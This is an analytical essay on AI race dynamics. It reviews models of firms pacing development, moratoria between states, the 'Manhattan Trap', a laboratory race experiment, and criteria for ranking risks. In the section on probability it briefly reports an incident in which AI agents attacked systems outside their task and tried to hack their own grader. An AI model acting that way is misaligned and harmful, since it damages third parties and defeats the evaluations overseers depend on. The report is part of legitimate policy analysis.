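Real developers can watch one another and change speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen only when the best model is above the threshold. Its likelihood stays the same or rises as the best model moves further above the threshold.

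Only the best model creates risk, so a firm that is behind can catch up without adding to the danger. The strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing therefore gives the two firms different rules:

- The follower races until it catches up.
- The leader races to whatever distance above the threshold is most profitable, which may be zero, and then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. At the threshold, it advances at speed g. If the threshold is too far behind, the leader never pauses.
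- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it. If they start slightly above it, both pause. If they start far above it, both race, because waiting would cost too much growth while leaving them exposed to disaster.

Whether firms will follow these rules depends on how much profit they lose by slowing down. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. A firm that slows from full speed to g gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If its rival slows too, the firm regains (1 − g)β, so slowing together costs it only (1 − g)(α − β).

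Fudenberg and Koh compare these costs with the danger of racing, h. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as profitable as it is under the actual risk. There are three possibilities:

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
- If h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
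- If h is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and h = 0.9. The limits are 0.5 and 1, so both equilibria exist. Two firms that start level at the threshold earn 0.40 each by pacing and 0.345 by racing, in units of their starting profit, so racing lowers their earnings by 14 percent. But a firm that expects its rival to race should race too. A leader that slowed down until the rival caught up, then resumed racing, would earn only 0.340. Such firms would gain from an agreement but cannot get its benefits by slowing down alone.

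Pacing is easier when disaster is more likely, firms are more patient or safety research moves faster. If the rate of disaster above the threshold is constant, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the limits in the example from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. But when risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

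Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can see a rival's model only when the rival deploys it, a firm that breaks the truce can race unseen until then and build a lead that its rival cannot undo. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if the delay before rivals see a new model is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could shorten this delay by tracking models inside the companies.

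The newer result seems to contradict the 2013 model's finding that knowledge makes races more dangerous, but competitors can use the knowledge differently in each case. In the 2013 model, a team decides only once, so if it sees a close rival, cutting safety may be its best option. When firms choose repeatedly, each can respond to a rival's acceleration by speeding up too, and the prospect of that response discourages cheating. AI companies make decisions repeatedly, so the newer result is probably the better guide to whether inspections would help.

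The firms in this model slow down only to protect their own profits. An accident that killed hospital patients but left both companies in business would not restrain them, so the model gives no reason to expect companies to slow down voluntarily for most of the externalities they neglect. The model also leaves out real companies' option to spend more on safety research and raise the threshold faster.

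### When a moratorium serves a state's interest

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but governments have more at stake than profits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when self-interest would lead two states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses. The model assumes a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if the winner paused. A state that pauses can still build superintelligence later, so this moratorium is closer to a long safety delay than to a permanent ban.

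A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a safe win by its rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe gives both states −C, whichever of them caused it. With W = 1 and C = 0, a catastrophe is no worse than losing, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed for an enmity of 1. Roussel and colleagues let C be much larger, because extinction could be far worse than losing a contest for power.

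A state does best to pause against a rival that pauses if

C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − exp(−B)) × L − 1

and against a rival that races if

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (exp(B) − 1) × L − 1.

Here s is the safety level of a racing state, 0.85, and L is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. The advantage from racing is B = (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. For two equally capable states, L is one half, and the formulas give these limits:

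| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two limits, each state wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. States pause more readily when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when they are less certain that a sprint would succeed.

A large lead makes a joint pause easier to reach if both governments greatly fear a catastrophe, but tempts the weaker state to race if they fear it only moderately. Suppose W = 1, σ = 0.1 and one state leads by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing against a paused rival. The leader pauses whatever its rival does once C is above 1.4, but the rival keeps racing until C reaches 3.6. At C = 2, for example, the leader pauses while its rival tries to overtake it. Above 3.6 both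 pause, whereas evenly matched states might still race at any C up to 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. Part of their evidence is President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety, but Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Because states act on the harm their leaders perceive, a change of government can undo this progress.

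### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Some advocates of racing accept that it is dangerous but think the United States has no choice. They see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence imply a different game. They take two assumptions from the race's advocates: that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Without defending either assumption, they argue that racing is dangerous in three ways if both are true.

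Racing could lead to war. If a US project could end China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, China would have a reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons China might not attack, and they find a problem with each. China might not understand the stakes, but then the United States would not need to race it. The project might stay secret, but its use of electricity, chips and researchers would be hard to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety. Better security does not solve the problem, because China has more reason to attack if its spies cannot steal the research. Without that security, the United States gains little from going fast.

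Another danger is loss of control, because an AI system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the people who built it. Katzke and Futerman add that only very fast progress could bring a decisive advantage, since rivals would notice slower progress in time to copy or stop it. But very fast progress also leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system.

The remaining danger is to democracy, because whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the public as over China.

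Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. The table gives one state's payoffs. (The printed version swaps the 2 and the 0, but the accompanying text makes the intended order clear.)

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will hold back too. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be worth more than the 10 from mutual restraint, so a state would do better to race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

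The outcome therefore depends on how a state values racing alone. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 10, complete success at 12 and failure at 0, where success means avoiding war, keeping control of the AI and preserving democracy. If it has an independent 90 percent chance of achieving each, it has a 73 percent chance of achieving all three. Racing alone is then worth 8.7, so the state prefers restraint. At 95 percent each, racing alone is worth 10.3, and the state is back in a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments could therefore agree on what the dangers are and still disagree about whether they face a prisoner's dilemma.

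A government might also race because it does not trust its rival to stop. Katzke and Futerman imagine that US leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if the United States builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If they think a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control, they will build it. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to 5 percent would reverse that decision, even if US leaders cared only about their own country.

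Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add the danger that the United States might lose the race. They are less sure that a race would provoke a deliberate attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power over its data centres. But a race could also lead to war by accident. AI capability is harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so in a crisis each side might think it was stronger. Governments that feared a sudden attack might also let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons. Taiwan is a likely place for such a crisis, because China claims the island, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

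One safety argument for racing comes from Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to build a large lead and use part of it to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues object that the country would have to gain this lead without provoking an attack, and that its government would then have to want to use it for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would.

The models partly support Aschenbrenner. When teams in the 2013 model know one another's capability, the winner's safety level rises with its lead. In the moratorium model, a state that is far enough ahead pauses even if its rival races. But both models take the lead as given. If China speeds up in response to the US, the gap may stay the same while both countries reach dangerous capabilities sooner, with less safety research done.

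The argument that racing is self-defeating does not apply to everyone who wants the United States to stay ahead. Someone may care about exports or a modest military edge without believing in a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

### How people race in a laboratory

These models assume that competitors calculate their best strategy, which real people may not do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people recruited online played rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each.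 If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Each pair played with only one of these maximums.

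In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each at a maximum risk of 10 percent, but only 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. At the two higher risks, both players would therefore do much better if they always chose Safe. But a player facing an opponent who always chose Safe could win with a single Unsafe choice. Even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player would have only a 10 percent chance of a setback and an expected reward of 99 units.

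The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but the group averages differed by only 3 percent of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.03). People who took bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing how the first participants behaved, and its results differed from those of the other two by about a third of a standard deviation (0.34 and 0.32).

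The finding in the title comes from unplanned analyses. The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In a different analysis, which accounted for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout, the odds ratio fell to 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance, so some of the apparent copying may come from differences between pairs.

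The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. But this result was statistically significant in only one of the four main models that included race position, and the pattern did not hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe.

Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment cannot show that competition makes people less careful. The results also may not carry over to AI development. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, the stakes were a few pounds, and players could not negotiate or ask a regulator to step in. Company boards and governments also deliberate for longer than the players did. The copying is still worth testing in more realistic settings, because if decision-makers copy rivals' risks, one careless developer could affect the whole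 industry.

### Competition between companies and between countries

Companies in one country share a government that can fine them for breaking a safety rule. Countries have no authority above them, so an agreement between them lasts only while each prefers to keep it. Rendall and colleagues therefore think that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a country but is much harder to use between countries. But antitrust law may prevent companies from agreeing to slow down together, and governments face no equivalent law. So to do this, companies need a legal requirement or clear permission, and governments need a way to check on each other.

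Companies and governments also have different things to lose. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would kill a thousand people or a million. A government has a stronger reason for restraint because it has to care about its whole population. But enmity is probably also higher between governments, since a country may fear that losing a race would threaten its independence, and not just its sales as with a company.

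Countries can reduce the risk of losing control of a superintelligence without any agreement. No government benefits if its rival loses control, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent it. Rendall and colleagues point to a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

The commercial and international races interact when a country regulates its own companies but its rules don't cover a foreign rival. In a simple example, two US companies can each develop their next model carefully or rush it. A careful company loses customers to a US competitor that rushes and to the foreign rival. The foreign rival takes $1 billion from each careful company if it is far behind, and $4 billion if it is close behind. The table shows what each US company earns, in billions of dollars.

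| Foreign rival | Both careful | Rushes while the other is careful | Careful while the other rushes | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Far behind | 9 | 13 | 4 | 8 |
| Close behind | 6 | 13 | 1 | 8 |

A voluntary agreement fails in all three cases because a company always earns more by rushing. Now suppose the government imposes a $5 billion fine on any company that rushes. A company that rushes while the other is careful then earns $8 billion after the fine. That is less than it would earn by being careful if the foreign rival is absent or far behind, so both companies stay careful. If the foreign rival is close behind, they would earn only $6 billion each by being careful, so they rush and pay the fine.

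An $8 billion fine would make both companies comply with the rule even if they had a close rival, but they would still have a reason to lobby for repeal, because each would earn $6 billion under the rule and $8 billion without it. With a distant rival or none, both would earn more under the rule than if both rushed, so they would have a reason to defend it.

The government might still be right to keep the rule. If careful development spares the public $6 billion in expected harm and costs the two companies $4 billion, the country gains $2 billion. But if officials think the foreign rival's extra sales would do more than $2 billion of harm to national security, they should drop the rule. How close officials think the rival is affects their estimates of both the companies' costs and the security threat, so companies that dislike the rule have a reason to exaggerate the rival's progress.

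Even a safety rule that benefits the country may not last. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state is not a single player, and that a US president's party also has to win elections every few years. Voters can see a lost contract or a closed office before the next election, but not a disaster that the rule prevented. Export controls and other measures that slow the foreign rival would make the rule easier to keep by putting the rival further behind. An agreement binding the rival to the same rule would help more, because careful US companies would no longer lose customers to the rival.

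## Criteria for ranking the concerns

A US legislator voting on a three-month wait between AI models has to weigh the dangers of hasty companies, concentrated power at home and a rival nation's AI programme. Two legislators who agree on all the facts can still rank these dangers differently, because one may care most about how likely a harm is and the other about whether anyone could undo it.

### How large is the danger?

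Probability is the chance that a harm will occur within a given period. The concern about hasty companies usually ranks higher on this criterion, because commercial pressure already exists and can do damage without any hostile plan. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), describes an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded its performance. He says that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese domination is less likely, because it depends on several uncertain steps. A damaging cyberattack using a Chinese model would require far fewer, so the ranking depends on which harm from a rival is being considered.

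Severity is how much harm a risk would cause if it came about. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, breaks it down into the number of people affected, the effect on each person and how long the effect lasts. A rival's decisive strategic advantage and extreme power concentration at home both rank high on severity, since either could affect billions of people for generations. Most externalities of AI products affect far fewer people, although a company that lost control of a superintelligence could do as much harm as any dictator. People are poor at judging such differences by intuition. In a study that 80,000 Hours cites, people were willing to pay about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil spills as to save 200,000.

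A harm is reversible if people can later undo it. Voters can replace a bad government and a company can withdraw a faulty product, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, argues that a regime that relied on AI would be unusually hard to remove. AI could make strikes and uprisings useless, and could go on enforcing a dictator's values after the dictator died. Power concentration therefore ranks high on this criterion. The concern about China ranks just as high if China could dominate every other country, because no outside power could then threaten its government. Lost exports rank low because US companies could win them back with a better model.

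Ranking the concerns by how soon the harm could come also favours the concern about haste and the fear of surveillance, which governments already carry out. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in the incident could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Rulers who no longer need their citizens are probably further off, but estimates vary widely. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be as little as one or two years away. The researchers Hadshar cites saw an even chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. A distant danger can still be urgent if the defence against it takes a long time to build, as new chip factories do.

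### What can extra effort achieve?

Neglectedness is how little others are already doing about a problem. The first people to work on it can take the easiest opportunities, so their efforts usually achieve more. This criterion favours power concentration. Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on the extreme, AI-driven kind and, as of September 2025, of one public grant programme, worth $4 million. The Pentagon's request for AI in fiscal 2027 is about 12,000 times that amount. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because much of the Pentagon's money would buy computing for its own use. Courts, journalists and antitrust lawyers also restrain powerful people without mentioning AI. But even if the comparison is wrong by a factor of 100, the Pentagon's request would still be about 120 times as large.

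Tractability, or solvability, is the extent to which extra effort would reduce the danger. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* defines it as the share of a problem that people would solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. That share might be 10 percent or more for an easy problem and 1 percent for a hard one.

The concern about rivals scores well on tractability because the United States and its allies control much of what Chinese developers need. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Amodei thinks the danger from haste has become more tractable too. He argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI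 might go wrong. He now believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

So few people have tried to prevent power concentration that it is hard to judge how tractable the problem is. Hadshar thinks that audits of AI models look promising but that automation may be too strong a force to resist. Publicising the danger could also inspire ambitious people to seek such power. For now, she advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly.

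A person's own influence also matters. US legislators can bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so for them this criterion favours domestic concerns. An official who enforces export controls may be able to do more about China. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* includes "personal fit" among its criteria for a similar reason. People who agree about the dangers may therefore be right to work on different ones.

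A ranking by size can differ greatly from a ranking by benefit per unit of effort, as these invented figures show:

| | Rival's AI programme | Power concentration at home |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 100 units | 40 units |
| Current spending | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Share solved by doubling spending | 10% | 2% |
| Harm prevented by doubling spending | 10 units | 0.8 units |
| Harm prevented per extra $100 million | 0.1 units | 0.8 units |

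The rival's programme is two and a half times as dangerous as power concentration and five times as tractable. Yet an extra $100 million does eight times as much good if spent on power concentration, because so little is spent on it now. This advantage shrinks as that spending grows. If each doubling prevents the same amount of harm, the next dollar does equal good on either concern once spending on power concentration reaches $800 million.

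Estimates like these are too rough to settle close cases, and a donor would still have to ask whether a particular project was likely to work. They also cannot resolve policy conflicts, such as whether to impose a waiting period.

### Who bears the harm?

Many people think it is worse to impose a risk on others than to accept one for oneself. Hasty companies do badly by this standard because they collect the revenue while outsiders bear many of the losses. Concentrated power also does badly because the people who lose their say have seldom agreed to it. The journalist Garrison Lovely objects on similar grounds in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), writing that no one voted for AI companies' attempt to replace human workers.

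This criterion also divides people who worry about China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes Amodei conceding that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by the Chinese Communist Party. That repression should matter little to someone who counts only harm to Americans. Someone who counts everyone equally should give it a lot of weight, but should also count the people in China and elsewhere whom a reckless American company could harm.

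### A test for racing

Suppose a government has to choose between racing and pacing. Let the future be worth 1 if its own side leads, r if the rival leads, and 0 if there is a catastrophe that ruins both. Under pacing, the chance of catastrophe is c, and w is the chance that the government's own side leads if there is no catastrophe. Racing adds Δw to the chance of leading and Δc to the chance of catastrophe. The expected values are:

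- Pacing: (1 − c) × (w + (1 − w)r)
- Racing: (1 − c − Δc) × (w + Δw + (1 − w − Δw)r)

Subtracting one from the other shows that racing is better when

(1 − c − Δc) × Δw × (1 − r) > Δc × (w + (1 − w)r).

The left side is the benefit of a higher chance of leading, and the right side is the harm from a higher chance of losing everything.

For example, let w = 0.8, Δw = 0.1, c = 0.05 and Δc = 0.05. Racing raises the chance of leading from 80 to 90 percent and the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 10 percent. The left side becomes 0.09 × (1 − r) and the right side 0.04 + 0.01r, so they are equal when r = 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured any of them.

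| Value of a rival lead (r) | Value of an own-side lead after racing | Pacing | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.798 | 0.828 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.912 | 0.882 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.798 | 0.747 |

In the last row, racing concentrates power at home, which makes a lead for the government's own side less valuable. The government still considers a rival lead very bad, but it should now pace rather than race. Racing stops being worthwhile once it reduces the value of an own-side lead by about 4 percent. Someone who greatly fears China can therefore oppose racing because of its effects on the United States.

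Hadshar tells a fictional story in which this happens. Fearing that China will overtake it, the US government puts all American AI development under a secret council and gives the leading company three of the nine seats. The president later tries to block that company's merger with a competitor, but the attempt fails because economic models produced for the council predict that blocking it would let China pull ahead. The company's executives end up powerful enough to take over the council, though they no longer need to.

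Amodei wants to prevent such an outcome by limiting what democracies do with AI. He would have them use it for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. If governments kept to these limits, a democracy's lead in AI would keep more of its value. But a government that thinks it is losing the race has a reason to relax them.

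The result also depends on Δw, the amount by which racing raises the chance of leading, which has to allow for the rival's reaction. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* suggests that China might obstruct a US project, start its own or, in an extreme case, attack first. If China speeds up as much as the United States, Δw is close to zero. In the example, Δw must be at least 4.4 percentage points for racing to be worthwhile, even if a rival lead would be as bad as a catastrophe. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they help or hurt the US position.

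### How bad would a Chinese lead be?

The value of r depends on the kind of lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that the United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, hospitals and government offices. An American company might also release the best model in September and lose its place to a Chinese one in October. If a Chinese lead were that brief, r would be close to 1. A value as low as 0.2 makes sense only for a lasting lead that gives China power over other countries.

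But Katzke and Futerman, as well as Astral Codex Ten, point out that the kind of AI that could produce such a lead is also the kind most likely to escape control, so a low r tends to come with a high Δc. If racing raised the chance of catastrophe in the example by 10 percentage points instead of 5, it would score 0.782 at r = 0.2, slightly less than pacing.

The argument for a low r starts from political freedom. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead because whoever leads in AI can shape its rules, and that the CCP is the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. China has no free national elections, and its government censors the press and jails critics, so people who came under its power would have good reason to expect less freedom. It is less clear how many people outside China a Chinese lead would affect. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*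 argues that other countries should judge a state by its aggression abroad, and a government can repress its own citizens without trying to rule people in other countries.

Personal loyalties can also influence the estimate. OscarD (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, supports the United States in the race and asks whether this is simply selfish, since he comes from Australia, has American friends and has spent more time in the US than in China. He tries to answer by considering how a Chinese lead would affect human flourishing, the risk of misaligned AI and the risk of war. A Chinese official could do the same calculation with the countries reversed and conclude that China should race.

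Lock-in, the lasting entrenchment of one set of rulers or values, makes any difference between the two governments matter more, because a repressive government does more harm over centuries than over ten years. But it also makes it more dangerous to be wrong about one's own side. If a US president or company could make its power permanent, it would not matter much that the country had been a democracy when it took the lead. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thinks advanced AI would by default undermine democracy everywhere, for much the same reasons as Drago and Laine.

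The way democracies behave is another reason to think that r is higher than Anthropic suggests. Mowshowitz writes that the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic counts against it too. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), OpenAI, which stepped in as a supplier, says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement leaves broad room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. But Anthropic was able to sue the government and win in one court, and journalists reported the dispute in detail. A Chinese company would be very unlikely to manage that. This is an advantage of the American system, but it lasts only as long as courts and the press can restrain the people who control the AI.

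Amodei also supports a low r by arguing that projects associated with the CCP "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Bauschard replies that Amodei is inconsistent, because he fears that AI will escape human control when he discusses safety but assumes that it will obey the Chinese government when he discusses China. The incidents at American companies also suggest that those companies are not preventing these risks very well.

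Some people expect China to be more careful, because a party determined to stay in power has a strong reason to stop any AI that might threaten it. But China's political system could also make the danger worse, because officials who fear punishment may hide bad news from their superiors, and an engineer who warned the public could go to prison.

If AI were equally likely to escape control whichever country led, r would stay the same. A 20 percent risk would reduce the value of an American lead from 1 to 0.8 and that of a Chinese lead from, say, 0.5 to 0.4, which is still half as much. But if only a Chinese lead carried the 20 percent risk, r would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, and racing would beat pacing in the example by 0.846 to 0.836.

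The evidence about political freedom is strong enough to put r below 1 for a lasting lead, at least for people who value that freedom. But it doesn't support a particular value of r, and in the example the choice between racing and pacing changes at 0.5. So saying only that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one doesn't make the case for racing.

### How individuals rank the concerns

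In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranked the groups that might use AI to seize power or entrench themselves: the CCP first, democracies competitive in AI second, other autocracies third and AI companies fourth. Mowshowitz found it curious that the companies came so low. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei called it "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to name such companies as the next tier of risk. He warned that they could use their products to "brainwash" users and said that their governance deserved a lot of scrutiny.

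This list ranks only the dangers of people abusing AI to seize power, which is one of five risks in the essay. The others are AI that acts against people's wishes, its use for mass destruction, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast change. By September 2026, Amodei was worried enough about losing control of AI to want US companies to slow down, but only by as much as their lead over China allowed.

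Others would not slow down even that much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, ranks competition with China first and agrees with Trump's instinct that the United States has to win. Bauschard takes a middle position. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and wants it to have enough AI to deter and resist an attack. But, like Katzke and Futerman, he fears that an overwhelming American lead might provoke China.

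Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, stresses domestic power. In the ECPS interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves extremely quickly, at around 50 percent within five years. He then named the dangers of AI acting against human interests, AI companies using it to undermine democracy, and governments taking it over for authoritarian purposes. Lovely also puts domestic power first, but for a different reason. He thinks Americans would reject the attempt to replace them with machines if asked, so even a company that used AI responsibly would be acting without their consent.

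According to Hadshar, 80,000 Hours ranks AI systems that seek power for themselves as the top problem. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* explains that it has also put AI-enabled power grabs by people near the top of its list. 80,000 Hours includes great power conflict among its core problems, but lists it after both. Its rankings show where it thinks an additional person can do the most good, so they give extra weight to neglected problems. A Pentagon official could accept these rankings and still consider war with China a greater danger.

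Policymakers can give high priority to the risk of rivals gaining the advantage without starting a race. Werner (2024) argues in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that AI is too powerful for the United States to let its rivals get ahead. But she shares the worry that talk of a race could create one, and thinks it might even lead China to attack Taiwan. She recommends giving other countries controlled access to frontier models on secure hardware, so that they have less reason to fear being left behind.

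### Can one policy address several concerns?

Some people argue that the concerns don't need ranking, because the same policy can address more than one. One test is whether the policy reduces one danger without increasing another.

Better security at AI companies does well because it addresses more than one concern. It makes a model's parameters harder for Chinese spies to steal, which Werner considers the most important step in preserving the US advantage. Hadshar adds that it also makes it harder for an insider to tamper with a model and give it a secret loyalty. Audits of the goals a model has learned can likewise reveal both accidental results of training and deliberate tampering. Both measures take time and money, so a company in a hurry may neglect them.

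Even cooperation with China may require some of the same preparations as competition. *Contain and verify the endgame of US China AI competition* argues that the conditions the United States would need to win the race would also help the two countries agree to end it. One of these conditions is verification. A government that can tell what its rival is building is better able to compete and to check whether the rival is keeping a promise.

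Other policies each address only one concern but can coexist. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei supports both transparency laws, which require US companies to disclose more about their risks, and export controls, which slow Chinese developers. But limits on dealing with China can reduce companies' revenue. Before its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve companies linked to the CCP. A competitor less concerned about China could have taken those customers.

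The results are more mixed for policies that spread AI across several countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argues that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and recommends that a coalition pool its land, electricity, capital and supply chains. A coalition would be harder for China to outbuild, and no single government would control all the computing power. Chatham House, a British think tank, similarly argues that if countries outside the race did not have to buy AI from two countries and a few dominant companies, those governments and companies could put less pressure on them.

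However, spreading AI among countries does not spread power within each one. Tech Policy Press' *How national AI clouds undermine democracy* warns that governments that build their own AI computing centres to avoid depending on foreigners may combine state authority with corporate technology without effective democratic oversight. Citizens would then be safer from foreign pressure but more exposed to surveillance by their own government. The article calls for enforceable oversight, audits and the right to leave a provider.

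Government oversight of AI companies can have a similar side effect. Hadshar notes that it may make a power grab harder for a company but easier for an official. Whether it reduces the total danger depends on who supervises the officials. If reports about dangerous models go only to the White House, only the president learns which companies have the most useful systems. If the reports also go to Congress and independent auditors, a president would find it harder to exploit that knowledge in secret.

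A three-month wait that binds only US companies fails the test, unless other policies keep the US lead large enough to absorb the delay.

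## How experts and the public rank the concerns

Amodei, Davidson and 80,000 Hours rank the concerns differently. Surveys can show how common these views are among experts and voters, but few include a question comparing the commercial race with the international one.

### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds. This lets experts correct misunderstandings without deferring to the most famous person in the group. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

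The experts estimated how much harm each risk would do by September 2030 in two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. For each risk in each scenario, every expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, financial losses of at least $100 billion and a global collapse of democracy.

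The table gives results for four of the five most severe risks. The fifth, false information, had a severity of 3.44. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters varies.

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
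| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
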